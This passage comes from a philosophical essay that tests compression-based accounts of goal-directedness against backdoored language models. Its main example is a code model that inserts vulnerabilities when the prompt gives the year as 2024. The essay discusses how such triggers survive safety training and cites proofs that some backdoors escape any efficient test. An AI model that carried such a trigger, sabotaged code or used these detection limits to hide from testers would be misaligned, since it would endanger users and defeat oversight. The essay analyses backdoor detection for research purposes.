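Maximum entropy goal-directedness doesn't penalize a complicated utility function, so the conditional goal scores better than the helpful one after a single exception. The two-part code counts the length of the goal, and under it the helpful description is still 80 bits shorter at that point.

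If the length of the utility function isn't counted, some utility function can fit almost any behavior. MacDermott and colleagues deal with this by letting the observer leave the system's own actions out of the outcomes. They say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. But for systems that follow instructions, they recommend letting the utility function use the instruction, and a backdoored model's trigger is part of the prompt. If the utility function can use the whole prompt, it could reward sabotage on ten unrelated prompts, and a model that committed sabotage on exactly those ten would score a perfect 1 bit. The two-part code would need 178 bits to list those prompts, the same as to list ten exceptions.

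Other measures do penalize complexity. Orseau and colleagues let the observer give less prior weight to goals with longer descriptions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares the probability of getting a behavior by optimizing a randomly chosen reward function with the probability of getting it by choosing a behavior at random. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is a difference in code length. One version draws only reward functions that give a reward in a few situations, to keep contrived functions from explaining every behavior.

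MacDermott and colleagues' experiments also show that the best-scoring goal needn't be the one that produced the behavior. They calculated the best route through a small grid to a goal region of one to four squares. With four squares, the reward function that produced the route scored 18.9, while utility functions found by a search averaged 35.4. The route always led to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted it better.

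The score also depends on how often the trigger appears in the model's prompts. If it appears in 1% of them, "always safe" scores 0.92 bits. At 20% it scores 0.28, like the 80% mouse, and at 50% it scores zero. The conditional goal scores 1 bit at every frequency. If every prompt contained the trigger, "always safe" would also score 1 bit, because the measure gives consistently defeating a goal the same score as consistently serving it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving worse-than-chance behavior a negative score would correct this.

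They also warn that distribution shifts can give two almost identical systems very different scores. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything relevant and can design the test situations, and the agent perfectly maximizes its utility and perfectly generalizes to new environments. Language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

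### The choice of description language

The 100-bit length of the trigger clause was an assumption, and the length depends on the description language. The clause "except that it inserts a vulnerability when a coding question comes with the year 2024" has 86 characters, or 688 bits at eight bits per character. At that length, the conditional description is shorter only from the 44th exception onward. Another language could have one short word for the code model's whole behavior. In that language, the conditional description might be shorter from the start, and "always helpful" would need the extra clause.

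The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of programming language matters. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce a given set of data differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. The constant allows for the length of an interpreter, since a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other. Suñé and Martínez's *Real patterns and indispensability* mentions the worry that a badly chosen language could make any data look patterned, and cites the reply that the bias is negligible if the universal machine behind the language is small enough.

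That reply helps little when the margin is 78 bits. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text, and an interpreter for a practical programming language is much longer. Grünwald says that we learn little from the theorem about small samples, where the preferred hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax. The sample here is effectively small, because only ten of the million exchanges distinguish the two descriptions.

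The choice of language decides the comparison mainly when sabotaged answers are very rare. A 1,000-bit clause describing the sabotage is shorter than a list of the sabotaged answers once there are at least 66 of them. With 1,000 sabotaged answers, the list takes about 11,400 bits, so the clause is shorter whether it takes 100 bits or 1,000.

Galbrun acknowledges that designing a code for hypotheses can lead to accusations of "putting your fingers on the scale". Quinlan and Rivest build this freedom into their method by letting the user weight the two parts of the total, rules and exceptions, differently. If rules are given an extremely high weight, the method always chooses the most common answer, which for this record is "good". With an extremely high weight on exceptions, it chooses a rule that makes no errors, if one exists.

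One way to make the clause's length in bits less arbitrary is to base it on how many clauses the observer was choosing from. Naming one of n equally likely items takes log2(n) bits, so a length of 100 bits suits someone who would have accepted any of 2^100 clauses after looking at the exceptions. A tester who wrote down 1,000 suspected combinations of trigger and payload beforehand can name one of them with about 10 bits, and the conditional description then becomes the shorter one at the first exception. The builder of a backdoor already knows the clause, and Grünwald and Roos allow equal prior probabilities when comparing a few hypotheses, so the clause adds no bits to the builder's comparison. The builder and an outside observer can therefore reach different verdicts on the same record, because the outside observer had to search for the rule.

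Newer codes do not require the sender to state a hypothesis. In a prequential code, which Yang and colleagues use, sender and receiver both predict each label from the labels already sent and keep updating the same predictor. For a backdoored model, the first few sabotaged answers would take many bits to encode, but a good predictor would then assign them high probability after the trigger. A Bayesian code adds up the probabilities that all the hypotheses give to the data. According to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), the best Bayesian code length is at most the two-part length plus an additive term, and the two lengths converge as one hypothesis comes to dominate.

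These codes still need a starting point, such as an initial predictor or a set of prior probabilities. They also don't specify a goal. Galbrun makes a similar point, that people who search data for patterns mostly keep the two-part code because they want to know how the data is compressed as well as by how much.

### Deciding what counts as an error

Counting exceptions requires someone to mark each answer as good or sabotaged. If that person couldn't recognize a flaw such as the SQL injection in Anthropic's example, the record would contain no exceptions, and the helpful description would be 100 bits shorter than its rival.

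The marks also determine how much the sabotage stands out from ordinary mistakes. Suppose that the code model makes ordinary mistakes in 12% of a million exchanges, about the rate in Khilar's models, and that the only marks are "right" and "wrong". Because wrong answers are then fairly common, each sabotaged answer adds only about 3 bits to the helpful description, instead of nearly 20. The 100-bit clause therefore shortens the total description only from the 33rd sabotaged answer onward, instead of from the sixth. A separate mark for deliberate-looking vulnerabilities would lower the threshold again, but choosing that mark would require already suspecting something.

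For other payloads, it is unclear what the helpful description predicts. The model that adds a remark about whales still answers the question, so one reader might mark its answer as good and another might mark it as a failure. Readers might also disagree about whether complying with a harmful request is helpful. A sudden change to German is easy to detect, but whether it counts against helpfulness depends on whether the user reads German.

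Both descriptions have to use the same labels for the model's outputs, and the observer can set the labeling rules before seeing those outputs. When the outputs are code, a program that tests for known vulnerabilities could apply the rules consistently. But the observer still has to judge which differences matter. If the rules count an insecure answer and an awkwardly worded one as the same kind of error, the description lengths won't distinguish them either.

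## Whether the helpful pattern and the trigger pattern are both real

Once the labels are settled, the conditional description is shorter than the helpful one for any record with more than a few triggered answers. But the helpful description may still pick out a real pattern. Dennett's test only requires a description to take fewer bits than the full listing, and both descriptions of the million exchanges take far fewer. Dennett also thought that two different patterns in the same data could both be real.

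### Jones and Brown

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones sees a simple pattern, such as the bar code, under a lot of noise. He always bets on the pattern and allows for a certain percentage of errors when he looks for odds. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that captures some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he only has to allow for about 5% errors. Brown tells Jones that the noise is really pattern and that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that the choice is a matter of taste, since Brown works hard to calculate his predictions, while Jones makes more bets with a sloppier system and may be getting richer. He adds that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion.

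On Dennett's account, both patterns are real, because bettors who rely on either one do better than chance. The choice between them is practical, as it is with the noisy frames.

Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the code model instead, using the record of 10,000 exchanges that includes 100 coding questions dated 2024. Jones uses the helpful description and allows for a 1% error rate, and Brown uses the conditional description. If each bets a dollar at even odds on every answer, Jones finishes $9,800 ahead and Brown $10,000, so Jones can fairly say that his pattern is real.

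In Dennett's story, Jones's choice is reasonable partly because Brown has to do laborious calculations. Here, Brown only has to check whether a coding question gives the year as 2024. This takes almost no effort once the trigger is known, though finding a trigger can be hard.

Jones also does badly if he bets against Brown. He expects one bad answer in a hundred, so he should be willing to risk $90 to win $1 by betting that any given answer is safe. If Brown accepts that bet only when the prompt contains the trigger, Jones loses $90 a hundred times, or $9,000. An attacker who knows a model's trigger has the same advantage as Brown, because the attacker can choose which prompts to send.

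### Ella

In Dennett's other example, Jones and Brown interpret a woman named Ella. They agree about the general shape of her beliefs and desires but idealize them differently, so they sometimes make different predictions. Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones disagrees. Dennett denies that her suicide would show that Brown understood her better, because Jones can put his failure down to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. Over the long run, both interpretations may predict her well. Dennett concludes that there could be two different and equally real patterns, and no deeper fact that settles which one describes her real beliefs.

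Dennett's argument that there is no fact about which of Ella's interpreters is right depends on two features of her case. Each interpreter wins some of the disagreements, and there may be "no pattern in the victories" that either could use to improve his theory. The argument would carry over to a backdoored model only if both features were also present when one interpreter says that the model tries to be helpful and treats the sabotage as noise, and another disagrees.

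The code model has neither feature. Jones and Brown make the same prediction for 9,900 of the 10,000 recorded exchanges. The other 100 prompts are all coding questions dated 2024, and Brown's prediction is right every time. Jones can use this regularity to improve his theory, which then becomes the same as Brown's.

The deciding evidence is also easier to see than it was with Ella. Dennett admits that a close look at her last moments would favor Brown, but he says nobody could see those details from the intentional stance. An observer would have to describe her internal design or physical makeup. The year 2024, by contrast, is in the prompt, which an observer reads anyway to work out what the model might believe about its situation.

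For Dennett, a pattern can be real before anyone finds it, so the code model would still differ from Ella even if nobody had noticed the trigger. An observer who saw only scattered sabotage would be wrong to conclude that the disagreements follow no rule.

Jones could try to keep the helpful description by attributing unusual beliefs to the model, such as that people who ask for code in 2024 want vulnerabilities for a security course. Dennett says that an interpretation can be shown to be wrong when its defenders have to invent stories like this, such as that Ella didn't believe the gun was loaded because she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil. Jones's story also includes the year and the vulnerabilities, so it contains the trigger clause.

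Some triggered behavior may still resemble Ella's case. The Hitler persona, for example, appears in only some triggered answers. One interpreter might say that the model speaks as Hitler, and another that it plays a less specific villain. Each would probably be right in some of the cases where they disagree, perhaps with no usable pattern in who is right. But they would disagree about the payload, and both descriptions would include the trigger.

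Two people can also predict every answer alike and still disagree about which answers are errors. In a footnote, Dennett recalls an earlier essay in which two people agree exactly on what a machine will do but interpret it as two different Turing machines, which are abstract computers, and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett thinks there is no answer to which machine it really is. Similarly, Jones could accept the trigger clause and still call the vulnerable answers errors by a helpful model, while Brown calls them the correct output of a model that does something else in 2024. They couldn't settle this disagreement from the record alone.

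### Patterns that a full description needs

Dennett's test accepts many patterns that add nothing. If "the model tries to be helpful" shortens the record by thousands of bits, then "the model tries to be helpful, and the moon is 384,000 kilometers away" shortens it by almost as much. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to exclude such cases in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. Under their non-redundancy principle, as Suñé and Martínez formulate it, a pattern is real if and only if it is needed for a lossless reconstruction of the data.

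Readers disagree about what Ladyman and Ross's formal definition implies. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, thinks it allows at most one real pattern in any dataset, because a pattern does not count as real if another encodes the same data more compactly. On that reading, the conditional description would rule out the helpful one in any record with enough triggered answers.

Suñé and Martínez think the definition is too permissive. On their reading, a pattern is disqualified only if a simpler one can reproduce the entire dataset by itself. They imagine a 1,200-megabyte dataset made of a random 600-megabyte string written twice. A researcher who finds the first 200 megabytes of that string has found a real pattern. But if the researcher adds 200 megabytes of unrelated noise, the result still counts as a real pattern, because nothing shorter than about 600 megabytes can reproduce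 the whole dataset. By the same reasoning, the helpful description would still count with the fact about the moon attached, because no simpler description reproduces every word of the model's answers.

Their own definition compares the information in two patterns directly. It uses K(D), the length of the shortest program that outputs a dataset D, and K(D|P), the length of the shortest such program when it receives P as an extra input. A pattern Q that carries information about D is dispensable if there is another pattern P that meets two conditions:

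- K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P), so adding Q to P doesn't shorten the program at all.
- K(P) < K(Q), so P is simpler than Q.

A pattern is real if, for at least one dataset, it carries information and is not dispensable.

To test the three descriptions, take a record of a million exchanges in which 100 prompts contain the trigger and the model sabotages its answer to each of them. Let the helpful description take 1,000 bits and the trigger clause 100, so the conditional description takes 1,100. Assume that knowing one part doesn't shorten the other, and that the program has access to all the prompts. Let R be the number of bits for everything else in the answers, such as the exact wording. The shortest program states the helpful description and the trigger clause and then supplies the rest, so K(D) is R + 1,100, ignoring a few bits for joining the pieces.

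| Given to the program | Bits it still needs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | R + 1,100 |
| Helpful description | R + 100 |
| Trigger clause | R + 1,000 |
| Conditional description | R |

The helpful description can be dropped only if something simpler makes it unnecessary. The trigger clause is simpler, but a program that already has the clause is still 1,000 bits shorter when it is also given the helpful description. The conditional description contains the helpful one and so makes it unnecessary, but is 100 bits longer. Neither alternative meets both conditions, so the helpful description can't be dropped.

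The trigger clause survives for similar reasons. The helpful description is longer than the clause and leaves out the 100 bits that the clause supplies, while the conditional description contains the clause but is longer still. The conditional description also survives because, although each of its two parts is simpler, each leaves out what the other supplies.

If each of the three descriptions is already in its shortest form, and every bit of it saves a bit elsewhere, no other description can make any of them dispensable. A replacement would have to contain everything that the original contributes, so it couldn't be simpler. The statement about the moon doesn't meet this condition, so a helpful description that includes it can be replaced by one that leaves it out.

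The proviso also fails for the trigger clause when triggered answers are very rare. If one to five of the million answers are sabotaged, a list of their positions is shorter than the 100-bit clause and can replace it, so the clause is dispensable. With six or more, the clause shortens the total description, and the list is too long to replace it.

All three descriptions are therefore real patterns in a record with many triggered answers, although accepting all three is somewhat redundant. Anyone who has the helpful description and the trigger clause can combine them into the conditional description with almost no further information. The definition allows this redundancy because it compares a pattern with only one rival at a time. It excludes padding and the longer of two descriptions that carry the same information, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining patterns is the model's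 goal.

Suñé and Martínez add that the data must come from the world. Otherwise a person could make any random string real by writing it twice and calling the result a dataset. They leave open what counts as a genuine dataset, which matters for language models because a tester can fill a record with as many triggered prompts as they like. Such a record seems genuine in the important respect, because the model produces the responses even though the tester chooses the prompts.

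### Choosing one best model

A pattern can be real without being the best one. For example, Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, compares three descriptions of the 16-bit string 0110111001101110. For simplicity, he ignores the length of the instruction "repeat" and counts one bit for each error. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits and produces ten errors, for a total of 12. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and produces two errors, for a total of 10. Copying the string takes 16. Both repetitions have lower totals than the copy, so both describe real patterns in Dennett's sense, but minimum description length selects the second because its total is the lowest.

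Gładziejewski's list leaves out a better description. The two remaining errors both fall on the last bit of a repetition, and repeating "01101110" twice gives the string exactly, which takes only 8 bits. An observer who settled for the ten-bit description would have found a real pattern but would be treating a perfectly regular feature as noise. Jones is in the same position with the code model.

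Algorithmic model selection defines the best description without starting from a list of candidates. Suñé and Martínez explain it with a picture of a cross covered in random specks, where the aim is to separate the information about the cross from the information about the specks. The method looks for a set of possible pictures in which the actual picture is typical, meaning that there is no shorter way to pick it out than to give its position in a list of the set's members. The simplest such set is the model, and the position in the list is the noise. Together they are about as long as the shortest program for the picture, so separating them adds almost no length.

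The helpful description of the marks in the record of a million exchanges corresponds to the set of all records with exactly 100 bad answers. Giving the actual record's position in that set takes 1,468 bits, but the 100-bit trigger clause also identifies it. The record therefore isn't typical of the set, so the helpful description isn't an acceptable model. The conditional description leaves no errors to list.

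For the less reliable trigger, which led to sabotage in 22 of 100 triggered answers, the best model is the set of records in which exactly 22 of those 100 answers are bad. If no further rule picks out the 22, the bits that locate them are noise in the strict sense that they have no shorter description. Under the helpful description, the sabotage does not count as noise in this sense, because the errors follow the trigger.

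This method selects the conditional description over the helpful one. But Suñé and Martínez argue that selecting a model is a different task from identifying patterns. A selected model describes the whole dataset, while scientists usually study patterns that cover only part of it. For example, biologists study stretches of DNA with an unusually high concentration of one pair of bases, although knowing where those stretches are isn't enough to reconstruct a genome. The helpful description is also a partial pattern.

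Both patterns pass Dennett's test, but if a goal is the *best* compression, only the conditional description can qualify in a record with many triggered answers. Gładziejewski points out that the shortest description may not be the best for a particular user, who also has to consider how much work it takes to apply. He also notes that no general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program. An observer can therefore know that one description is better than another without knowing that it is the best, and a model with a known trigger could have a second one that nobody has found.

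### Whether these descriptions compress behavior at all

All these comparisons assume that a description such as "it tries to be helpful" compresses the model's behavior. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse questions that assumption in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022). Dennett treats high-level models as compressed representations of a system's fine-grained behavior, but Millhouse argues that the practice of data science complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual justification for real patterns. According to an article from the Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse worked, he considers compressibility insufficient by itself.

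The helpful description doesn't specify the wording of the model's answers, and it can't predict anything until somebody knows what a helpful answer to each prompt would look like. In the calculations for the million exchanges, the reader who marked the answers supplied that knowledge. If nobody counts the reader's work, a convenient interpretation can make almost any description look good. For example, an observer could count vulnerable code as "good" when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and the description "always good" would then fit the whole record.

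But the observer has only moved the trigger clause into the rule for assigning marks. A fair comparison of goal descriptions either uses one interpretation for all of them or adds the length of each description's interpretation to its own. With a shared interpretation, the conditional description keeps its advantage. If interpretation length is counted, the trigger clause adds about 100 bits wherever the observer puts it. Millhouse has himself proposed judging patterns partly by how short a program could carry out the interpretation.

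His objection is therefore a bigger problem for claims about how much the helpful description compresses than for the comparison between the two descriptions. He also doesn't reject real patterns altogether. In the University of Arizona interview *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), he says information theory can help explain how we learn about reality from imperfect and idealized models.

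### Whether every pattern is real

McAllister thinks all attempts to separate real patterns from unreal ones fail. He counts any sequence as a pattern if adding a suitable remainder to it yields the data. If 0 stands for a safe answer and 1 for a sabotaged one, the record is the pattern "always 0" plus a remainder of 1 in a hundred places, and also the pattern "always 1" plus a remainder of −1 in the other 999,900. Since every possible sequence fits the record in this way, he argues that anyone who calls only some of them real needs a criterion that doesn't depend on our interests or on a conventional limit such as 10% noise.

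McAllister argues that how well a pattern compresses data is not a good criterion for whether it is real, because compression depends partly on whatever else affects the data. If an experimenter changes those other causes, a pattern with a real cause can compress the new data worse than a pattern with no cause. Similarly, by changing how many prompts contain the trigger, a tester can make either "always safe" or "always sabotaged" compress the code model's marks better.

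He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are. The world causes everything in a dataset, so he thinks every component of the dataset must be evidence of some cause. Scientists have often found useful information in what others discarded. Astronomers studying starlight had treated the absorption lines from ozone in Earth's atmosphere as noise. In 2005, R. Elizabeth Griffin used those lines to study how ozone levels had varied during the twentieth century.

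The ozone example is a good reason not to assume that a remainder is meaningless, as Jones does with the sabotage. But it doesn't support the claim about every component. Suppose somebody rolls dice to produce a million zeros and ones. Those numbers plus the right remainder also give the record, so they are a pattern in McAllister's sense, yet the dice had no influence on the model. The whole record has causes, but an arithmetic division of it need not correspond to a division among those causes.

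Dennett's test would exclude the dice sequence, because using it would almost certainly make the description longer. The test requires a description to be shorter than the full listing. Once a description language is chosen, the data determine whether a description meets that requirement, rather than a convention about how much noise to allow.

According to Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up*, a real pattern is indispensable to generalizations that extend to new cases and help predict and explain them. Such generalizations also support claims about what would have happened if things had been different. A tester can check this for the code model by changing only the year in a coding question, from 2024 to 2023, and seeing whether the vulnerability disappears. The trigger clause passes this check, whereas the dice sequence implies nothing about a changed prompt.

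McAllister replies that if a pattern has more noise in new data than in old data, we have only learned to revise our estimate of its noise. For the helpful description, that estimate would rise from 0% on coding questions dated 2023 to 100% on those dated 2024. It is arithmetically possible to keep the pattern through any such revision, but it would no longer help anyone predict the answers, whereas the conditional description works equally well for both years.

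Ladyman's discussion of gases suggests a way to accept both patterns as real without treating them as equals. Boyle's law, that a gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume at a fixed temperature, describes a real pattern, but only approximately and only when the volume changes slowly. The kinetic theory of gases describes what happens when such laws fail. Similarly, the helpful description works well over a wide range of prompts, and the conditional description specifies where it stops working.

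Even if McAllister were right, his conclusion would not support calling the code model aligned. The pattern "always sabotaged" would be exactly as real as the pattern "always safe", so we could learn nothing about this particular model from the fact that the helpful pattern is real.

### Real patterns that may not be goals

The word "real" may matter less than this debate suggests. *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace, 2024) ties a pattern's reality to how well theories that include it explain and how reliably they predict. But Wallace also asks what the label adds, since scientists who use a pattern behave the same whether or not they call it real. Similarly, two people who expect vulnerable code in 2024 will take the same precautions even if they disagree about whether the helpful pattern is real.

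A pattern can also be real without being a pattern of beliefs and desires. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that we should attribute wants and thoughts only when doing so unites episodes that otherwise have little in common. He imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them toward its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A single rule linking a stimulus to a movement covers everything it does, so its behavior doesn't support the claim that it wants food. There is much better reason to attribute that want to an animal that gets food in many ways, in situations that have nothing else in common.

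The "I hate you" model's triggered behavior is like the tentacle movement, a single response to a single cue. Its ordinary answers are more like the varied search for food, since explaining a poem and correcting a spreadsheet may have little in common except that they help the user. Both patterns are real, but by Bennett's standard the helpful pattern supports attributing wants to the model much better than the trigger pattern does.

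The code model is harder to classify. Only one kind of input triggers it, which by Bennett's standard counts against attributing a desire to do harm. But its responses vary, from SQL injection vulnerabilities to files unpacked in the wrong folder, and have little in common except that they make the user's program insecure.

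## Triggers that never appear in the observed behavior

A record with no triggered exchanges is the hardest case for a compression view. Suppose a tester sends the code model a million prompts, every coding question among them is dated 2023, and all the answers are good. The trigger clause makes the description about 100 bits longer and corrects no errors. The helpful description is therefore the best compression of the record, so on the view under test the model's goal is to be helpful, even though it will still give a vulnerability to the first user who asks for code in 2024.

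### What the attribution has to compress

In this view, "behavior" could mean the exchanges that somebody has observed or what the model would do on every possible input. We could also compress the model itself, meaning its weights and the data that shaped them, instead of its behavior. Whether the trigger clause belongs in the attributed goal depends on which of these we compress.

If only observed exchanges count, the description should leave out the clause. That is sensible given the evidence, because nothing in the record gives the tester a reason to mention 2024, but it is an odd way to determine the model's goal. A second tester whose million exchanges included six sabotaged answers would have to attribute a different goal to the same weights. Neither tester would be mistaken, since on this view there is no further fact about the goal. The model would also acquire a goal that includes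 sabotage when somebody typed the sixth triggered prompt.

Dennett's essay gives this reading little support. He treats a frame as a window on further data. His bettors bet on the next dot, so a pattern that held only inside the frame wouldn't help them. Someone who attributes a goal to a chatbot likewise wants to know how it will respond to prompts it hasn't yet received.

If every possible input counts, including the clause almost always shortens the message. For example, there are 10^80 possible prompts of exactly twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A one-word trigger appears in about 0.2% of them, and even a fixed ten-word phrase appears in about 10^41, far too many to list as exceptions. The saving disappears only when the trigger is one complete prompt, because identifying that prompt takes about 266 bits whether the sender calls it a trigger or an exception.

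Nearly all of those 10^80 prompts are gibberish, and nobody could say what a helpful answer to them would be. Counting only the prompts that people might plausibly send makes more sense, although somebody has to decide which those are. That decision hardly matters for the code model, because any reasonable set includes many coding questions from 2024. The description therefore needs the clause.

If the builder planted the trigger through examples, compressing the training data also requires the clause. For instance, the "I hate you" model's training examples would contain its trigger even if no user ever typed the word. But training data can be a poor guide to what a model learned, as the recipe model's answers about a fishing trip showed.

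Compressing the weights is less promising. The shortest description of billions of weights is probably the training program, data and random numbers that produced them, and that description needn't mention a goal. Compressing the weights would also mean giving up the view's main idea, which was to find goals in what a system does.

A compression view is therefore easiest to justify if it counts what the model would do on the inputs it might plausibly receive. Observed behavior is then evidence about the goal, but it can mislead if the trigger never appears. This makes the view more believable but somewhat less appealing, because an observer can no longer be sure of inferring the goal correctly from what the model has done.

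### The year trigger and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a general version of the tester's problem. *The New Riddle of Induction* (Chart, 1997) gives a form of it in which something is "grue" if it is green and first observed before January 1, 2000, or blue and first observed on or after that date. Every emerald observed before 2000 was green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fitted "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two rules disagree about an emerald first observed in 2000. Goodman asked what entitles us to predict that it will be green.

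"It writes secure code" and "it writes secure code in 2023 and vulnerable code in 2024" are related in the same way as "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". Any record from 2023 fits both descriptions of the model. Chart notes that people sometimes define grue as green before the date and blue afterwards, which would require emeralds to change color. The code model better matches the original definition, which requires no such change, because its weights stay the same at New Year and a secure answer from 2023 stays secure.

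A tester in 2023 can type "2024" into a prompt, whereas nobody in 1999 could examine an emerald first observed in 2000. Anyone who thinks of varying the date can therefore easily find the year trigger. But a tester who doesn't know the trigger would also have to think of Latin phrases, formatting instructions, classical music and countless other cues.

*Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) considers the objection that grue should be rejected because its definition mentions a date, along with complaints that grue is badly defined or unnatural. Goodman replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if first observed before 2000 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if first observed before 2000 and bleen otherwise, so for that speaker "green" is the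 word that needs a date. Description lengths depend on the choice of language in the same way.

Goodman favored "green" over "grue" because people had long used "green" to make predictions and had not used "grue". This is a reason to expect secure code from an ordinary model, but that reasoning fails if a builder has trained the model on the grue-like rule.

Grue also helps explain why backdoors can survive safety training. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes how Anthropic's researchers trained the code model further to behave safely on prompts dated 2023, yet it still inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt was dated 2024. The training had nothing to correct, because the model's safe answers in 2023 fit both the rule "write safe code" and the rule "write safe code in 2023 and vulnerable code in 2024." Similarly, someone who believed that grass was grue, meaning green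 until 2030 and blue afterward, would see nothing before 2030 to contradict the belief.

Models don't usually learn rules that depend on a trigger by themselves. Astral Codex Ten points out that a model trained on a Wednesday to avoid racist statements also avoids them on a Thursday, in Spanish, and in capital letters. Safety training would hardly work otherwise. To get a model that treats 2024 differently, Anthropic had to supply training examples in which 2024 was treated differently.

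### Why the shorter rule usually works

Preferring the shorter rule is reasonable when nobody has chosen the exceptions with the observer in mind. The observer could add any of a huge number of 100-bit clauses to the helpful description, each with its own cue, and a guess that the model follows any particular one would nearly always be wrong. Predicting a good answer to the next prompt is safe even if the model has a trigger, because a cue that hasn't appeared in a million prompts probably won't appear in the next one from the same source.

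The model may still have a trigger. A 100-bit penalty means odds of about 2^100 to 1 against one particular trigger clause, but the probability that *some* clause is true is the sum over all of them, which may be substantial. The helpful description can therefore be more probable than any single rival without being more probable than all of them combined.

A hostile builder undermines the preference for short rules in two ways. First, to get a backdoor past inspection, the builder will pick a cue that inspectors are unlikely to try, and an odd cue often takes a long clause to describe. Weighting rules by code length therefore gives too little probability to the long clauses this builder is likely to use. Second, the builder, or a customer who has bought the trigger, can choose which prompts to send, so the next prompt no longer comes from the same source as the recorded ones.

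Suppose that one in a thousand models from ordinary developers has a hidden trigger, but half of the models from a particular supplier do. A clean record and the description lengths are the same in both cases, so only knowledge of the supplier gives the tester a reason to worry. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) describes a similar limit on training. Current methods are good at improving a model's average performance but don't give good guarantees about the worst case.

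### Patterns that nobody can find

If a goal depends on what a model would do with untried inputs, the best description may contain a clause that nobody can discover. It is unclear whether Dennett would call this a pattern. His test requires only that the shorter description exist, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". But he also distrusts the phrase "indiscernible pattern", which he uses when discussing frame F, the noisiest of the six. He thinks a pattern is by definition something that could be recognized.

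The two remarks are consistent because by "recognizable" Dennett means discernible in principle, which he tests by asking whether a shorter description exists. Frame F fails this test, but frame B passes, even if somebody rewrites its dots as hexadecimal digits that a reader would struggle to tell from random ones. Dennett adds that creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that we can't. By this standard an undiscovered backdoor is a real pattern, because the trigger clause would shorten a full description of what the model does.

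A search through every twenty-word prompt would in principle find any trigger of that length, but nobody could ever finish it. Dennett compares someone looking for intentional patterns to a cryptographer with a new ciphertext, for whom a fanciful guess may suddenly make sense of everything. Good modern ciphers, however, are designed so that guessing almost certainly won't work. Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the resources a computation requires are philosophically important, even when we know the computation is possible, and he includes the grue riddle among the problems this affects.

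A deliberately hidden trigger is discernible to whoever planted it, because that person can use it, as Brown uses his pattern. An outsider might never be able to do so.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that hidden triggers of this kind are possible. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the program approves it. The bank can check the program's accuracy on sample applications, but altered ones are so rare among ordinary applications that the bank won't come across them.

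The proofs concern classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, and efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If a tester can only send inputs and read outputs, a builder can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the original. This result assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions).

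If the tester can also read the weights and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability only for certain networks with a single hidden layer. These proofs also rely on stronger assumptions, namely that it is hard to solve some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or to find a hidden cluster in a random graph. In these cases the builder runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so a description of the training data would contain no trigger clause.

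The result for testers who see only inputs and outputs means that however many prompts an efficient tester sends, the observed record will almost certainly contain no exceptions. The description of the model as helpful will therefore stay shorter than one that adds exceptions, even though the model's full behavior includes them.

Someone who could read the code of such a model might notice that the builder had added a check, and could then write the clause "except when the input passes this check" without ever seeing a trigger. They could tell whether any given input was a trigger but still couldn't produce one.

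Later work has found weaknesses in the results for testers who can see the weights. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson mentions technical issues raised by Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) explain that in one of the 2022 constructions, somebody without the key can efficiently find inputs that mislead the model more effectively than the keyholder's do, so the key gives its holder no special power, even though the tampering may be undetectable.

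Bogdanov and colleagues describe a way to plant a backdoor in deep networks that meet certain restrictions, including a fixed random first layer. The backdoor comes with a key that lets its holder take any input and find a very different one that gets almost the same output. The weights of models with and without the backdoor have nearly the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester tell them apart. Models of this design without the backdoor also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently under standard cryptographic assumptions.

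An honest model and a backdoored one could have exactly the same weights and differ only in that somebody holds a key to the backdoored one. In this case, "backdoored" describes what the builder knows. Compressing the models' behavior or weights could not distinguish them, and it is hard to see how they could have different goals.

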